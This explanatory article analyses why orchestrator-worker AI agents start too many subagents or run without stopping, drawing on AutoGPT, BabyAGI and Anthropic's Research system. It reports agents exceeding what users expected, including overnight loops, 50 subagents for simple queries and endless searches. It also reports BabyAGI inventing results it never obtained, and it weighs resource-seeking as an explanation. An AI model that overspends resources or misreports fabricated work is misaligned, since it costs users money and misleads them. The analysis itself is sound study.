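# Overspawning and Runaway Compute Use in Orchestrator-Worker AI Agents

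## How one agent starts others, and how the cost grows

An orchestrator-worker system is an AI system in which one language model splits a task into parts and starts other model instances to do them. Coding assistants and research tools now commonly work this way. Since 2023, developers and users have reported such systems starting far more agents, or using far more tokens, than the task seemed to need. (A token is the unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word, by which providers measure and charge for model use.) One possible explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as resources. A more ordinary explanation is that the systems misjudge how much effort a task needs, or that nobody gave them a condition for stopping. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what happens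 when one agent starts another and how the cost grows.

### One request, step by step

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop and decides its own next step. The model itself only turns text into text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the loop, supplies the tools and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model outputs a final message with no tool call. From here on, "turn" means one call to the model together with any tools it requests, whereas Bolin uses the word for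 the whole process from request to answer.

An agent starts another agent with an ordinary tool call. Suppose a user asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to find out why customers can't log in and to fix the fault. The model might begin with a short plan and a search. If tracing the login code seems likely to require reading dozens of files, the model can call a tool named Agent, with a message describing that part of the job. The harness then starts a second loop for a subagent, also called a worker, and the first agent becomes an orchestrator.

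The subagent has its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, that window starts with a system prompt, the delegation message and, for most types of subagent, the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the code repository's state. It does not include the user's conversation or the files the orchestrator has already read. The subagent searches and reads for as many turns as it needs. The material it gathers stays in its own window, and the orchestrator receives only a final report, as the result of the tool call.

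The harness then calls the orchestrator's model again with the report appended. The model may write its answer, edit the code itself, or emit more Agent calls, several at once if the parts can run in parallel. The number of subagents that one agent starts is its fan-out, and the number of levels of subagents below the orchestrator is the delegation depth. Nobody has to set the fan-out in advance. By default, Claude Code won't start a new subagent while twenty are running, but Anthropic sets no limit on the total over a session. Within that limit, the number depends on how many Agent calls the model emits.

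### What one agent reads

A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the history on every turn. Lecture slides from UT Austin give an example in which an 8,000-token output, re-read on each of the next eight turns, adds 64,000 tokens of input.

The general case takes three quantities. Let p be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, t the number that each turn adds (the model's output plus the tool's result), and n the number of turns. The first turn reads p tokens, the second p + t, the third p + 2t, and turn n reads p + (n − 1)t. Adding these up gives

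total input tokens = np + tn(n − 1)/2.

The starting prompt's contribution grows in proportion to the number of turns. The accumulated history's contribution grows roughly with the square of that number, so it dominates in a long run. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) arrives at the same sum for a group of N identical agents, in the simpler case where the starting prompt is no longer than any other turn. The formula assumes that all turns are equally long and that the harness never shortens the history. Real turns vary in length, and many harnesses replace old material with a summary when the window fills up, after which growth is closer to linear.

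With p = 10,000 and t = 2,000, one agent that works for 20 turns reads 580,000 tokens, of which 200,000 are starting prompt and 380,000 are history. Twenty turns is short by current standards. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published runs of coding agents, covering two harnesses and two models, and found median lengths of 60 to 134 turns depending on the combination. The number of turns explained 84% of the variance in log cost, against 4% for the average size of the tool results. This correlation suggests that n is the quantity to watch, though Kumar does not claim that the turns could be removed without losing successes.

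### When delegation saves tokens

Suppose the 20-turn job splits into four independent parts, and four workers take 5 turns each. Each worker reads 50,000 tokens of starting prompt and 20,000 of history. Together they read 280,000 tokens, less than half of what the single agent read. Starting prompts still account for 200,000 of those tokens, because there are still twenty turns and a worker reads p on each one. The workers save tokens only on history, since none of them re-reads what the other three have found.

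If five workers each repeat the whole job, perhaps because the delegation messages were vague, they read 2.9 million tokens. Four workers that need 8 turns each, 32 in total, read 544,000 tokens, which is still fewer than the single agent reads. If they need 9 turns each, they read 648,000, which is more.

The orchestrator's own tokens also count toward the total. If it calls the model once to launch the four workers and once to read their reports, and the delegation messages and reports add 8,000 tokens, the orchestrator reads another 28,000 tokens.

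These are token counts, and the bill is only loosely proportional to them. Providers store the part of a prompt they have already processed and charge much less for reading it again. exe.dev's *Expensively Quadratic* reports that, for one Anthropic model, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new input token, and an output token costs five times as much as a new input token. The right-hand column below shows the example with the 90% discount for cached tokens. It assumes that each worker starts with an empty cache and leaves out the small surcharge for writing to the cache.

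| Arrangement | Input tokens read | Cost, in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 20 turns | 580,000 | 101,200 |
| Four workers, 5 turns each | 280,000 | 92,800 |
| Five workers, 20 turns each | 2,900,000 | 506,000 |

The advantage of a clean division nearly disappears. With the orchestrator's share included (about 19,000 at these prices), the four workers cost slightly more than the single agent. Duplication is still five times as expensive. The advantage returns on longer jobs. At 100 turns, four workers with 25 turns each cost less than half as much as one agent, even with the discount and the orchestrator included.

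Actual systems get widely varying shares of the caching discount. Kumar calculated that near-ideal caching would cover 98.6% of the input tokens in those coding runs, so pricing them all at the full rate overstates the cost about sevenfold. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured savings of 41 to 80% on agent tasks across three large providers. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that the share of reused input can fall to 1% or lower in applications that keep rearranging their context, such as deep-research tools. The undiscounted column gives the realistic cost for such tools. Long histories still cost money even with a good cache. exe.dev found that cached reads made up 87% of the total cost by the end of one ordinary coding session, which cost $12.93.

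Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained two versions of the same small model, one that worked alone and one that could launch copies of itself, and compared their token use on the tasks that both solved. In an artificial crafting game, where making one item means first making its ingredients, the lone agent used an average of 8.6 million tokens on the hard tasks, and the delegating agent used 1.2 million. On the easy tasks, the lone agent used fewer tokens, 25,000 against 34,000. Most of the delegations in the game ran in parallel. Hardly any ran in parallel in a web-research test where each search depended on the result of the last, and the delegating agent used 561,400 tokens on questions that the lone agent answered with 19,900.

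The arithmetic therefore holds both where delegation saves compute and where it adds to it, with some reservations. Applying exe.dev's price ratios to the reported counts shrinks the hard-task saving from sevenfold to about one and a half. The 28-fold gap in the research test arises partly because the lone agent was less thorough. It had learned only short, simple strategies and answered 24% of all the questions, compared with 40% for the delegating agent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* similarly advises users to delegate heavy reading and independent pieces of work, and to keep small jobs, edits to a single file and chains of dependent steps in one conversation.

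### Three standards for "too many"

When people complain that a system started too many agents, they may mean that it started more than the task needed, more than the user expected or authorised, or more than the result was worth. Any one of these can be true without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Overspawning means starting more subagents than a task needs to reach the same quality of result. The number of agents alone cannot establish this, because the definition depends on what fewer agents would have achieved. Forty subagents may be absurd for a spelling correction but reasonable for an audit of forty separate programs. Testing for overspawning requires running the same task on the same model with fewer agents, comparing the quality of the results, and repeating the runs enough times to rule out luck. Most user reports understandably lack this comparison, since few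 people will pay to repeat a task just to find out whether fewer agents would have been enough.

Token comparisons can easily mislead when the systems compared did different tasks. In the benchmark behind *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but only because the single agents were given the type of task that uses the most tokens. Anthropic's figure for its Research system, about fifteen times the tokens of a chat, doesn't show how many tokens one agent would have used on the same research.

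A comparison can hold quality fixed and count tokens, as Gandhi and colleagues did by looking only at tasks both versions solved. It can also hold compute fixed and compare quality, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) recommends. Multi-agent systems often do badly on this second test. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) supports the result in its title with an argument from information theory. The messages agents pass to one another are derived from the full context, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the full context does. This argument assumes that a single agent can hold and use all of that context, which is not the case for large jobs.

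*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) leaves input tokens out of its budget, because its single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote and counting them would mostly have penalised the multi-agent system for duplicated prompts. That is sensible for a study of reasoning, but when the complaint is about a bill, the duplicated prompts should be counted because the user pays for them.

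Establishing whether a run exceeded what the user expected or authorised is easier and requires no second run. The evidence is the request, the settings in force, any limit or approval the user gave, and a log of what the system then started. Authorisation is better documented than expectation: an instruction to use at most three subagents is on record, whereas surprise at an invoice shows only that the user had guessed lower. Users have little to base a guess on, and asking the model does not help much. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models' predictions of their own token use correlate only weakly with the actual figure (0.39 at best) and are systematically low. A user can therefore be shocked by the cost of a run that contained no waste.

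Whether extra agents are worth running depends on how much money they cost and how much someone values the result. The useful evidence is what the last ten agents added and what they cost. In the web-research test, the delegating agent cost far more than the single agent on questions both could answer, but it also answered questions the single agent could not. Whether that justifies the extra spending depends on the value of the additional answers and on whether anyone could have told beforehand which questions were hard. An agent that cannot tell will overspend on easy questions in order to solve the hard ones.

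### Too many agents, or no stop

Overspawning differs from a runaway run, which keeps using tokens after they have stopped improving the result. An orchestrator that launches fifty subagents for a simple question, collects their reports and answers has overspawned, but its run ended on schedule. A single agent that repeats the same failing test for 200 turns is in a runaway run, even though it has launched no subagents.

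Doubling the number of workers that each do the same 20-turn job doubles the tokens, and each level of delegation can multiply the number of workers. Lengthening a single agent's run increases its input more than proportionally. In the worked example, going from 20 turns to 200 multiplies the input by about 72, from 580,000 tokens to 41.8 million, unless the harness shortens the history during the run.

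The causes also differ. Overspawning starts when the model decides to delegate because it misjudged the size of the task or because its instructions pushed it towards using subagents. A runaway run happens when nothing ends the agent's loop. By default, the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, and Anthropic's developer documentation warns that without limits on turns or spending, it runs until Claude finishes on its own. Sometimes the harness prevents the model from finishing. Claude Code lets users attach a script that runs whenever the agent is about to stop and sends it back to work if the software's tests still fail. If the tests can never pass, the agent can never stop, so Anthropic's sample script lets the agent stop if the script has already sent it back once.

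A hard limit, which is a cap that the harness enforces whatever the model decides, therefore has to suit the specific fault. A cap on turns per agent would have stopped the repeated test, and a cap on the number of agents would have prevented the launch of fifty subagents with short jobs, but neither cap would have done both.

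## AutoGPT and BabyAGI: task loops without a stopping point, 2023

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two free programs from the spring of 2023, were the first agents to become widely known for running too long and wasting their users' money. Both used OpenAI's models of that period, so their failures don't show how well a current model judges effort. But each program was little more than a loop around a model, which makes it fairly easy to see what was missing.

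Toran Richards's AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) came out on 30 March 2023 and Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI on 2 April, according to *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, Latent Space's April 2023 guide to both projects. Both developers wrote ordinary software that repeatedly called an existing model, rather than training their own. AutoGPT had about 7,300 lines of code, and BabyAGI at first had fewer than 150. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), an early critique, reports that AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within seven days.

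### AutoGPT: one command at a time

A user gave AutoGPT a name, a short description and a few goals. The harness sent GPT-4 a prompt containing these and a list of about twenty commands. GPT-4 had to reply in a fixed format with a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism of the plan, and one command to run next.

Xiao reproduces one such step from an agent for building websites with the Vue software framework. The model's thought was to check for updates to Vue before starting on the website. Its reasoning was that the newest version would be the most stable, and its plan spelled this out in three lines. It wrote "None" under "criticism" and gave a Google search for the latest version as its command. The harness then asked the user to approve the search, ran it, added the result to the next prompt, and called GPT-4 again.

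AutoGPT had a command that declared the task complete and shut the program down, but GPT-4 had to issue it, and some goals had no clear endpoint. For example, Latent Space describes Richards's original demonstration as an agent that would run businesses with the sole aim of increasing the user's net worth.

AutoGPT's developers tried to limit waste by including the line "Every command has a cost, so be smart and efficient" in the prompt and asking for as few steps as possible. But the prompt included no prices or running total, so GPT-4 had no information about how much money a run had used.

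### BabyAGI: a queue that refills

BabyAGI worked through a queue of tasks with three prompts. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program with LangChain's software library, prints all three along with the code. In each cycle, the harness takes the first task off the queue and uses the execution prompt to have the model perform it in light of the overall objective. It then supplies the result in the creation prompt to get new tasks that do not overlap with the ones still waiting. Finally, it uses the prioritisation prompt to have the model reorder the queue. That prompt includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks."

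So a task leaves the queue only when the model has executed it, and only one task leaves per cycle. Let m be the average number of new tasks that a finished task adds. A queue that starts with one task and has not run dry then holds, after k cycles, about

1 + k(m − 1) tasks.

Suppose the queue starts with one task and each completed task adds m new tasks on average. If m is below 1, the queue empties after an average of 1/(1 − m) tasks, which is ten when m is 0.9. If m is above 1, the queue tends to grow with every cycle, though it can still empty early if the first tasks add too few new ones. If m is exactly 1, the queue's length drifts up and down, and it may take arbitrarily long to empty.

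LangChain's example run has the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco, and its first task is to make a to-do list. Each of the first two tasks was replaced by five new ones, so the queue grew from one task to five and then to nine. The new tasks included determining the probability of rain, although collecting data on rainfall was already on the list. "Publish the weather report" moved from fifth in the queue after the first task to ninth after the second. If every task had been replaced by five more, 401 would have been waiting after 100 cycles. The run ended after three tasks because the example sets a cap of three. According to a comment in the code, the program will "keep on going forever" without a cap.

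Two cycles are far too few to estimate m, and m might well fall as the model runs out of ideas, but nothing in the design makes it fall. The creation prompt doesn't invite the model to report that the objective has been met. The code also turns every non-blank line of the model's reply into a task, so a reply of "No further tasks are needed" would be added to the queue. A later adaptation added an instruction not to write complex to-do lists for simple objectives, which may lower m but doesn't give the loop a way to end. In LangChain's version, even if the queue were empty, the program would keep checking it, without using tokens, until the user shut it down.

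BabyAGI did one task at a time, with three model calls per cycle, whether five tasks or five hundred were waiting, so a long queue did not make it spend much faster. Each cycle became somewhat more expensive as the queue grew, because two of the three prompts included the task list, and a list that kept growing would eventually have overflowed the context window. The growing queue therefore kept the run from ending but did not increase the number of agents.

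### Why the loops went over old ground

Users complained mostly about repetition. Xiao mentions several who found AutoGPT still stuck in a loop after running all night. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, collected similar accounts, including those of a Reddit user who tried a few tasks and ended up paying for a loop, and another who said AutoGPT had completed none of their tasks. These accounts are anecdotes without logs, but the code does show how a program of this type could repeat itself.

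In LangChain's version of BabyAGI, the creation prompt lists the tasks still waiting but not the tasks already done, so the model can easily propose a finished task again. The execution prompt lists up to five earlier tasks by name, without their results. The effect shows in the weather example, where the second task produced a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit and the third gave the day's range as 60 to 70. The model invented both ranges because it had no access to weather data, and the harness never passed the first range to the call that produced the second. LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as able to "pretend to execute" tasks. Fortune (2023), by contrast, wrote that people could use it to plan and automatically execute a campaign to grow a Twitter following.

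AutoGPT had more memory, but that memory did not reliably prevent repetition. Its prompt stated that the model's short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words and instructed it to save anything important to files immediately. The program also kept earlier steps in a vector database, which finds text by similarity of meaning, and copied the closest matches into the current prompt. Because these matches were not a full record of what had been tried, a failed search could be missing from them, and running it again would have looked like a sensible next step. Latent Space quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on a related weakness, that these models were unaware of their own limitations, including their finite context window.

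Xiao instead blamed the small set of commands and GPT-4's limited skill at dividing problems. Solving a problem by splitting it requires recognising which pieces are small enough to do directly and noticing when two pieces are the same. Xiao thought GPT-4 was weak at both, so it might stop splitting at the wrong place or solve the same subproblem several times. He did not test this. His account also fits the memory explanation, because GPT-4 can't recognise a repeated subproblem unless the earlier one is in its context.

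AutoGPT could not reuse what it had worked out in an earlier run, so a user who had paid for a Thanksgiving recipe would pay in full again for a Christmas one. Xiao also describes this waste. Chatterjee suggests that it was the inability to reuse work that caused the loops, but that affects separate runs and can't explain why a single run keeps repeating the same steps.

Auto-GPT's early README described the program as an experiment rather than a polished application, said it might perform badly in complex business settings, and listed "Quite expensive to run" among its limitations. The developers later added a self-feedback mode, in which the agent compared its actions with its goals before continuing. This might have caught some loops, but Auto-GPT's *Usage* page warned that it would increase token use.

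### Continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT paused after every action until the user approved the next one. In the version that Xiao shows, users could type "y" to approve one command or "y -N" to approve the next N. They could also run the program in continuous mode, without approving any actions. The README advised against this mode, warning that it might cause the AI to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorise". Users could stop the program by pressing Ctrl+C.

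AutoGPT's current documentation for the 2023 agent also lists an option to set a hard limit on the number of steps in continuous mode when starting the program. A limit of 50 steps would have ended any of the overnight loops while the user was still awake.

So a loop could last all night only if the user had switched approval off or approved a very long batch in advance, without setting a low step limit. Such runs far exceeded what users expected, but it is hard to argue that they exceeded what users had authorised. Latent Space advised at the time that continuous runs were very likely to go wrong and needed close watching.

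### What a run cost

In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens for the version of GPT-4 with an 8,000-token context window. Xiao assumed that every step filled the window, with 80% input and 20% output. Each step would then cost $0.288, made up of $0.192 for 6,400 input tokens and $0.096 for 1,600 output tokens. He thought it not uncommon for a small task to take 50 steps, which would cost $14.40.

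This figure is probably high. The sample step that Xiao prints contains about a hundred words of output, which is far fewer than 1,600 tokens. With 200 output tokens, a step costs about 20 cents and 50 steps cost $10.20. Early steps would also have had less history to read.

Users reported costs of this size or smaller, most of them modest compared with later agent bills. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted by Chatterjee, was disappointed to have "wasted $10 of API access". A beginner's guide on the tutorial site ByteXD reported spending $1.59 on several uses of AutoGPT in a week, though some of that use may have been on the cheaper GPT-3.5. AutoGPT's developers, appealing for donations, wrote that a full day of development could cost as much as $20.

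An overnight loop could have cost hundreds of dollars. Xiao estimates that a call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. At that rate, eight hours of uninterrupted calls would make 2,880 steps and, at $0.288 each, cost $829. Neither Xiao nor Chatterjee gives the bill for an overnight run, so a few users may have lost that much without publicising it. Several things would have reduced the total, including time spent running commands, the use of GPT-3.5, and the spending limits that both the README and ByteXD urged people to set on their OpenAI accounts. Continuous mode itself limited spending only if the user set a number of steps.

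AutoGPT's small context window caused it to lose track of its work, but it did limit the number of tokens read at each step. On Xiao's assumptions, AutoGPT would read 1.28 million tokens over 200 steps, while the agent in the previous section's worked example, whose history kept growing, read 41.8 million over 200 turns. Because the window capped each step, AutoGPT's total token use grew only in proportion to the length of the run, and a wasted step used fairly few tokens. Agents with larger windows can keep more of their history in view, but they use far more tokens per turn when they get stuck.

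### One agent and a long list

AutoGPT had a command for starting other agents, and its prompt offered agents running on GPT-3.5 for simple tasks. Xiao thought this mechanism was at an early stage, with most of its potential untapped, and proposed as future improvements that agents run at the same time and exchange messages. None of the complaints that he and Chatterjee collected was about the number of agents. In BabyAGI, the model could not add agents, because what people called its "execution agent" and "task creation agent" were a fixed set of prompts.

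The 2023 cases were therefore mainly runaway runs, in which a single agent kept repeating a list of tasks. They show that a run can go on indefinitely without any delegation, simply because nothing ends it. Since they did not involve an orchestrator choosing to start many subagents, they are almost no evidence of whether a model that is free to delegate will start too many. Coding tools with much better models have since got stuck in loops as well.

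They are also weak evidence that AI systems seek resources. BabyAGI's harness called the model again whatever the model had answered, so the length of a run reveals nothing about what the model was aiming at. AutoGPT is slightly more informative, because GPT-4 could have declared the task complete and in the stuck runs did not. But a model that had lost sight of its earlier attempts would have behaved in the same way. Where an agent did pursue money, as in Richards's demonstration, the user had told it to. Instrumental convergence is a claim about resources as a means to some other end, and here money was the stated goal. (Whether language agents of this type would seek resources as a means is a question that philosophers have since taken up.)

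Neither program survives in its original form. Nakajima archived the first BabyAGI, and the current README refers readers to a snapshot from September 2024. Its replacement is an experimental framework for an agent that builds itself out of stored functions, which Nakajima does not recommend for production use. According to the project's package page, earlier efforts to expand BabyAGI had convinced him to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". AutoGPT became a platform on which users create, deploy and manage agents that run continuously. Its documentation lists the 2023 agent under "classic" and still includes the warning that continuous mode may run forever.

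## Anthropic's Research system and the 50 subagents, 2025

Anthropic's Research feature lets Claude, the company's AI model, answer questions by searching the web, the user's Google Workspace and other connected services. It relies on delegation, which played little part in AutoGPT and none in BabyAGI. For each question, a model determines how many other agents to start. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published on 13 June 2025, reports that early versions made errors such as starting 50 subagents for simple queries. The developers had watched their agents work step by step, so they were better placed to explain the errors than most users who complained, but they published little data.

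### From question to cited report

A lead agent receives the user's question, judges how complex it is, and decides how many subagents to use and what each should do. It saves this plan outside its context window, because the harness cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. It then starts the subagents. Each subagent runs a search, assesses the results, chooses the next search, and eventually reports its findings.

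The lead agent combines these reports and decides whether the question needs more research. If so, it can start more subagents or change its strategy. Otherwise, the findings go to a citation agent, which works out where each source belongs in the final report. The user then receives the report with its citations.

The lead agent can use too much compute by starting too many subagents in one round or by continuing to order new rounds. In the version that Anthropic describes, the lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a round to finish and could not redirect any of them in the meantime, so if one of fifty subagents found the answer with its first search, the other 49 would keep working.

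### What went wrong in the early versions

Besides the 50 subagents, Anthropic lists agents that searched the web endlessly for nonexistent sources and agents that distracted one another with too many updates. When the developers ran simulations with the system's exact prompts and tools, they also saw agents keep working after they had enough results, write overlong search queries and pick the wrong tools.

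All of this concerns early versions, and the post does not mention whether any customer used them. It calls overinvestment in simple queries "a common failure mode" but does not give a frequency. It includes no log of a 50-subagent run, no example of a query that triggered one, and no cost figures.

Even so, the report is good evidence of overspawning. Anthropic later decided that a simple query needs one agent, so by its estimate the system had started about fifty times as many as it needed. Anthropic did not publish a comparison of answers from one agent and from fifty, but the other 49 seem unlikely to have improved the answer to a short factual question.

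Anthropic's explanation is that agents "struggle to judge appropriate effort for different tasks". This is plausible, and it comes from people who had read the runs, but the early prompts may also have contributed. If those prompts urged the lead agent to be thorough and did not mention cost, it was partly following instructions when it started 50 subagents. Anthropic did not publish the prompts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each cause contributed.

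Some of the waste came from vague instructions rather than the number of agents. At first, the lead agent could write delegation messages as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Three subagents may well have been a sensible number for that question, but the message did not specify a period or divide the work. Since subagents do not see one another's searches, the two investigating 2025 could not tell that they were duplicating each other's work.

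The endless searches were runaway runs, and they have a cause of their own. A failed search is only weak evidence that a source does not exist, because the query may simply have been a bad one. Suppose an agent starts out believing with probability π that the source exists, and thinks that each search would find an existing source with probability q. After k independent failed searches, it should believe that the source exists with probability

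π(1 − q)^k / [π(1 − q)^k + 1 − π].

With π = 0.9 and q = 0.2, twenty failures bring the probability that the source exists down to 9%, and the agent has good reason to give up. With q = 0.02, the probability is still 86% after twenty failures. An agent that blames its queries for every failure can therefore keep searching for a very long time without reasoning badly at any step. Language models do not literally compute this formula, but the example shows that a limit on searches is useful because it ends the run even when the agent still thinks the source exists.

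### The rules for effort

The developers' main way of correcting these errors was to rewrite the prompts. To deal with overinvestment, they added rules that tie effort to the type of query. Anthropic gives the rules as follows:

- Simple fact-finding needs one agent making 3–10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison might need 2–4 subagents making 10–15 calls each.
- Complex research might use more than 10 subagents with clearly divided responsibilities.

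Fifty subagents making only three calls each would make 150 calls on a query for which the first rule allows ten at most.

With these rules, the lead agent chooses how many subagents to start by recognising the type of query instead of estimating a number from scratch, so its errors are smaller. If it mistakes a simple question for a comparison, it will start up to four subagents, which is wasteful but far fewer than fifty.

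Anthropic says the rules help the lead agent allocate resources and prevent overinvestment in simple queries, but its post gives no before-and-after measurement, such as the average number of subagents per simple query. The company could easily have produced that number, since it traces its agents' decisions in production. The developers also changed the delegation messages, the tool descriptions and the use of extended thinking (a mode in which Claude writes out its reasoning first), and each of these changes could also have reduced waste.

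A rule that reduces the number of subagents doesn't fix overspawning if it also makes the answers worse. The developers began testing with about 20 queries, a sample so small that a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Such a test can detect a jump from 30% to 80%, which according to the post a prompt change might bring early on, but not a small loss of quality from using fewer agents. Later the developers used a language model to grade hundreds of outputs on five criteria, one of which was whether the agent had used the right tools a reasonable number of times. The evaluation therefore took some account of efficiency, but the post reports no scores on that criterion.

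### What the published prompts contain

Anthropic also released example prompts from the system. ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, reproduces them in English beneath a Chinese translation of the post. jc-aiwiki, an anonymous wiki that summarises Anthropic's original files, gives the same limits on subagents and tool calls, which differ somewhat from the rules in the post.

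| Type of query | Rule in the post | Rule in the lead agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | 1 agent | 1 subagent |
| Comparison, or a few perspectives | 2–4 subagents | 2–3 subagents |
| Question with several sides | no separate rule | 3–5 subagents |
| Very broad question | more than 10 subagents | 5–10 subagents, maximum 20 |

The default for most queries is three subagents. The prompt's example of the last type is finding the birthplaces and ages of the chief executives of the Fortune 500 companies, for which it suggests ten subagents with fifty executives each. It also says that more subagents mean more overhead, and that a task that seems to need more than 20 usually needs a better plan.

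jc-aiwiki calls the maximum of 20 a hard rule. But the prompt allows an exception where more subagents are "strictly necessary", and the lead agent decides when that is. So the maximum is an instruction to the model, and a model that misjudges effort can misjudge necessity too. The limit on each subagent looks firmer. A subagent must stay under 20 tool calls and about 100 sources, and its prompt warns that it will be terminated if it exceeds them. If the harness carries out that threat, no single subagent can hunt for a nonexistent source all night. Nothing comparable in the prompts stops the lead agent from sending another subagent to look for it.

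The instructions also require the lead agent to stop creating subagents and write its report once further research would bring diminishing returns and it can give a good enough answer. For instance, if it has identified the five fastest-growing start-ups with high confidence, it should stop at once. This rule still relies on the model's judgement, but the judgement is easier than the one at the start because the agent now has results to assess.

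The prompt replaces the vague delegation message about semiconductors with a more detailed example, which takes up a long paragraph. In it, the lead agent asks for the current state of the supply chain crisis "as of 2025", which rules out the detour to 2021. It also names chip manufacturers whose quarterly reports the subagent should read first, lists government programmes to check, and describes the report the subagent should return. The lead agent must write a message like this for every subagent, so starting each one takes a little more compute, but the subagents are much less likely to repeat each other's work.

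Other instructions increase compute use. The lead agent must always start at least one subagent, even for a question like "What is the tax deadline this year?", so that a subagent gathers proper sources. It should also delegate all substantial information gathering to subagents. The subagent prompt recommends fewer than five tool calls for the tax deadline question but later requires at least five, so a subagent cannot follow both instructions. In ArthurChiao's copy, both appear in the same numbered process.

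These minimums guard against the opposite fault, answering from memory without checking. The corrected system therefore still uses more compute than it needs on some simple questions, because its developers preferred an unnecessary search to an unsupported answer. If a user complained that the system used a subagent and five searches to find a tax deadline, the fault would lie with the prompt.

### The push towards more parallel work

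While trying to stop the system from starting too many agents, the developers also had to make it do more at once. The early agents searched one step at a time, which Anthropic describes as painfully slow. The developers had the lead agent start three to five subagents together instead of one after another, and had each subagent use three or more tools at the same time. These changes cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries.

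Under the published prompt, the lead agent "MUST use parallel tool calls for creating multiple subagents" (typically three) at the start, unless the query is straightforward. The day after the post appeared, Willison (2025) highlighted this passage in *Anthropic*, a note on his weblog. Another part of the prompt conflicts with this instruction. When a question calls for several approaches to a single topic, the lead agent should start subagents in sequence, beginning with the most promising approach.

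Running subagents in parallel rather than in sequence can use more tokens. If each subagent covers a separate part of the job, such as fifty of five hundred chief executives, they all have to run anyway, so running them together saves time without adding tokens. But if the subagents are trying different routes to the same answer, the lead agent can run them in sequence and stop after the first success. Suppose there are five routes, each with an independent 50% chance of working. Trying them in sequence takes 1.9 subagents on average, while starting them together always takes five. A lead agent that launches everything in parallel can therefore overspawn even when each subagent has a reasonable chance of being useful.

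The early system did too much on simple queries and worked too slowly on complex ones. This fits a system that was bad at matching effort to the task better than one with a general tendency to acquire as much compute as possible, which would presumably have used parallel subagents on complex queries without prompting. This inference is tentative, because the post does not explain whether the early agents chose to search in sequence or the harness gave them no other option.

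Instructions like these also go out of date. Anthropic's developers tuned them to the Claude 4 models of 2025. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic now says that Claude Opus 5 delegates better without being told to.

### What the 90.2% gain compares

Anthropic's main justification for using several agents is an internal research evaluation in which a system with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system split the companies among subagents and found the correct answers, whereas the single agent searched slowly and sequentially and failed.

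The post gives neither system's score. If 90.2% is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, and the evaluation has a maximum score, the single agent scored at most about 53% of that maximum, because a higher score would put the multi-agent system above 100%. If the figure means percentage points, the single agent scored below 10%. Either way, the single agent failed a large part of the evaluation. A multi-agent system cannot improve on questions that a single agent already answers correctly, which are the questions for which 50 subagents are absurd.

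The comparison also does not control for compute. Anthropic does not report how many tokens either system used on the evaluation, and it attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to using enough tokens. A single agent with a larger token budget might therefore have achieved some of the gain, and comparisons at equal token budgets often favour the single agent. Willison, who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read the post, thought the key benefit was separate context windows, which let the system process far more material than fits into one window of 200,000 tokens. A larger budget would not give a single agent that capacity unless its harness were good at summarising what it had read.

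Anthropic's figures for two later models show much smaller gains on BrowseComp, a public test of how well browsing agents locate hard-to-find information. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 83.73% for the best single-agent set-up and 86.57% for the multi-agent one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives 74.01% and 82.07%. These are relative gains of about 3% and 11%, with the weaker model gaining more. They are not directly comparable with the 90.2%, because the test, the models and probably the single agent's settings were all different. Still, they suggest that using several agents is unlikely to nearly double a current model's performance on search tasks in general.

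### Tokens and success on BrowseComp

Anthropic also used BrowseComp in 2025 to find out what makes agents succeed. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. In the usual sense of the term, this means that predicting performance from token use gives a total squared error 80% smaller than always guessing the average. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95% of the variance. Anthropic concludes that the result validates spreading work across agents with separate context windows.

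The figure is a correlation, and it may not measure the effect of raising a token budget. Apart from one comparison of budgets and models, the post does not explain whether the developers set the number of tokens or only recorded how many the agents used. If they only recorded it, the correlation could arise partly because promising results lead agents to use more tokens. An agent that finds promising pages keeps reading, while one that finds nothing may give up early. The first will use more tokens and succeed more often, even if forcing the second to continue would achieve little.

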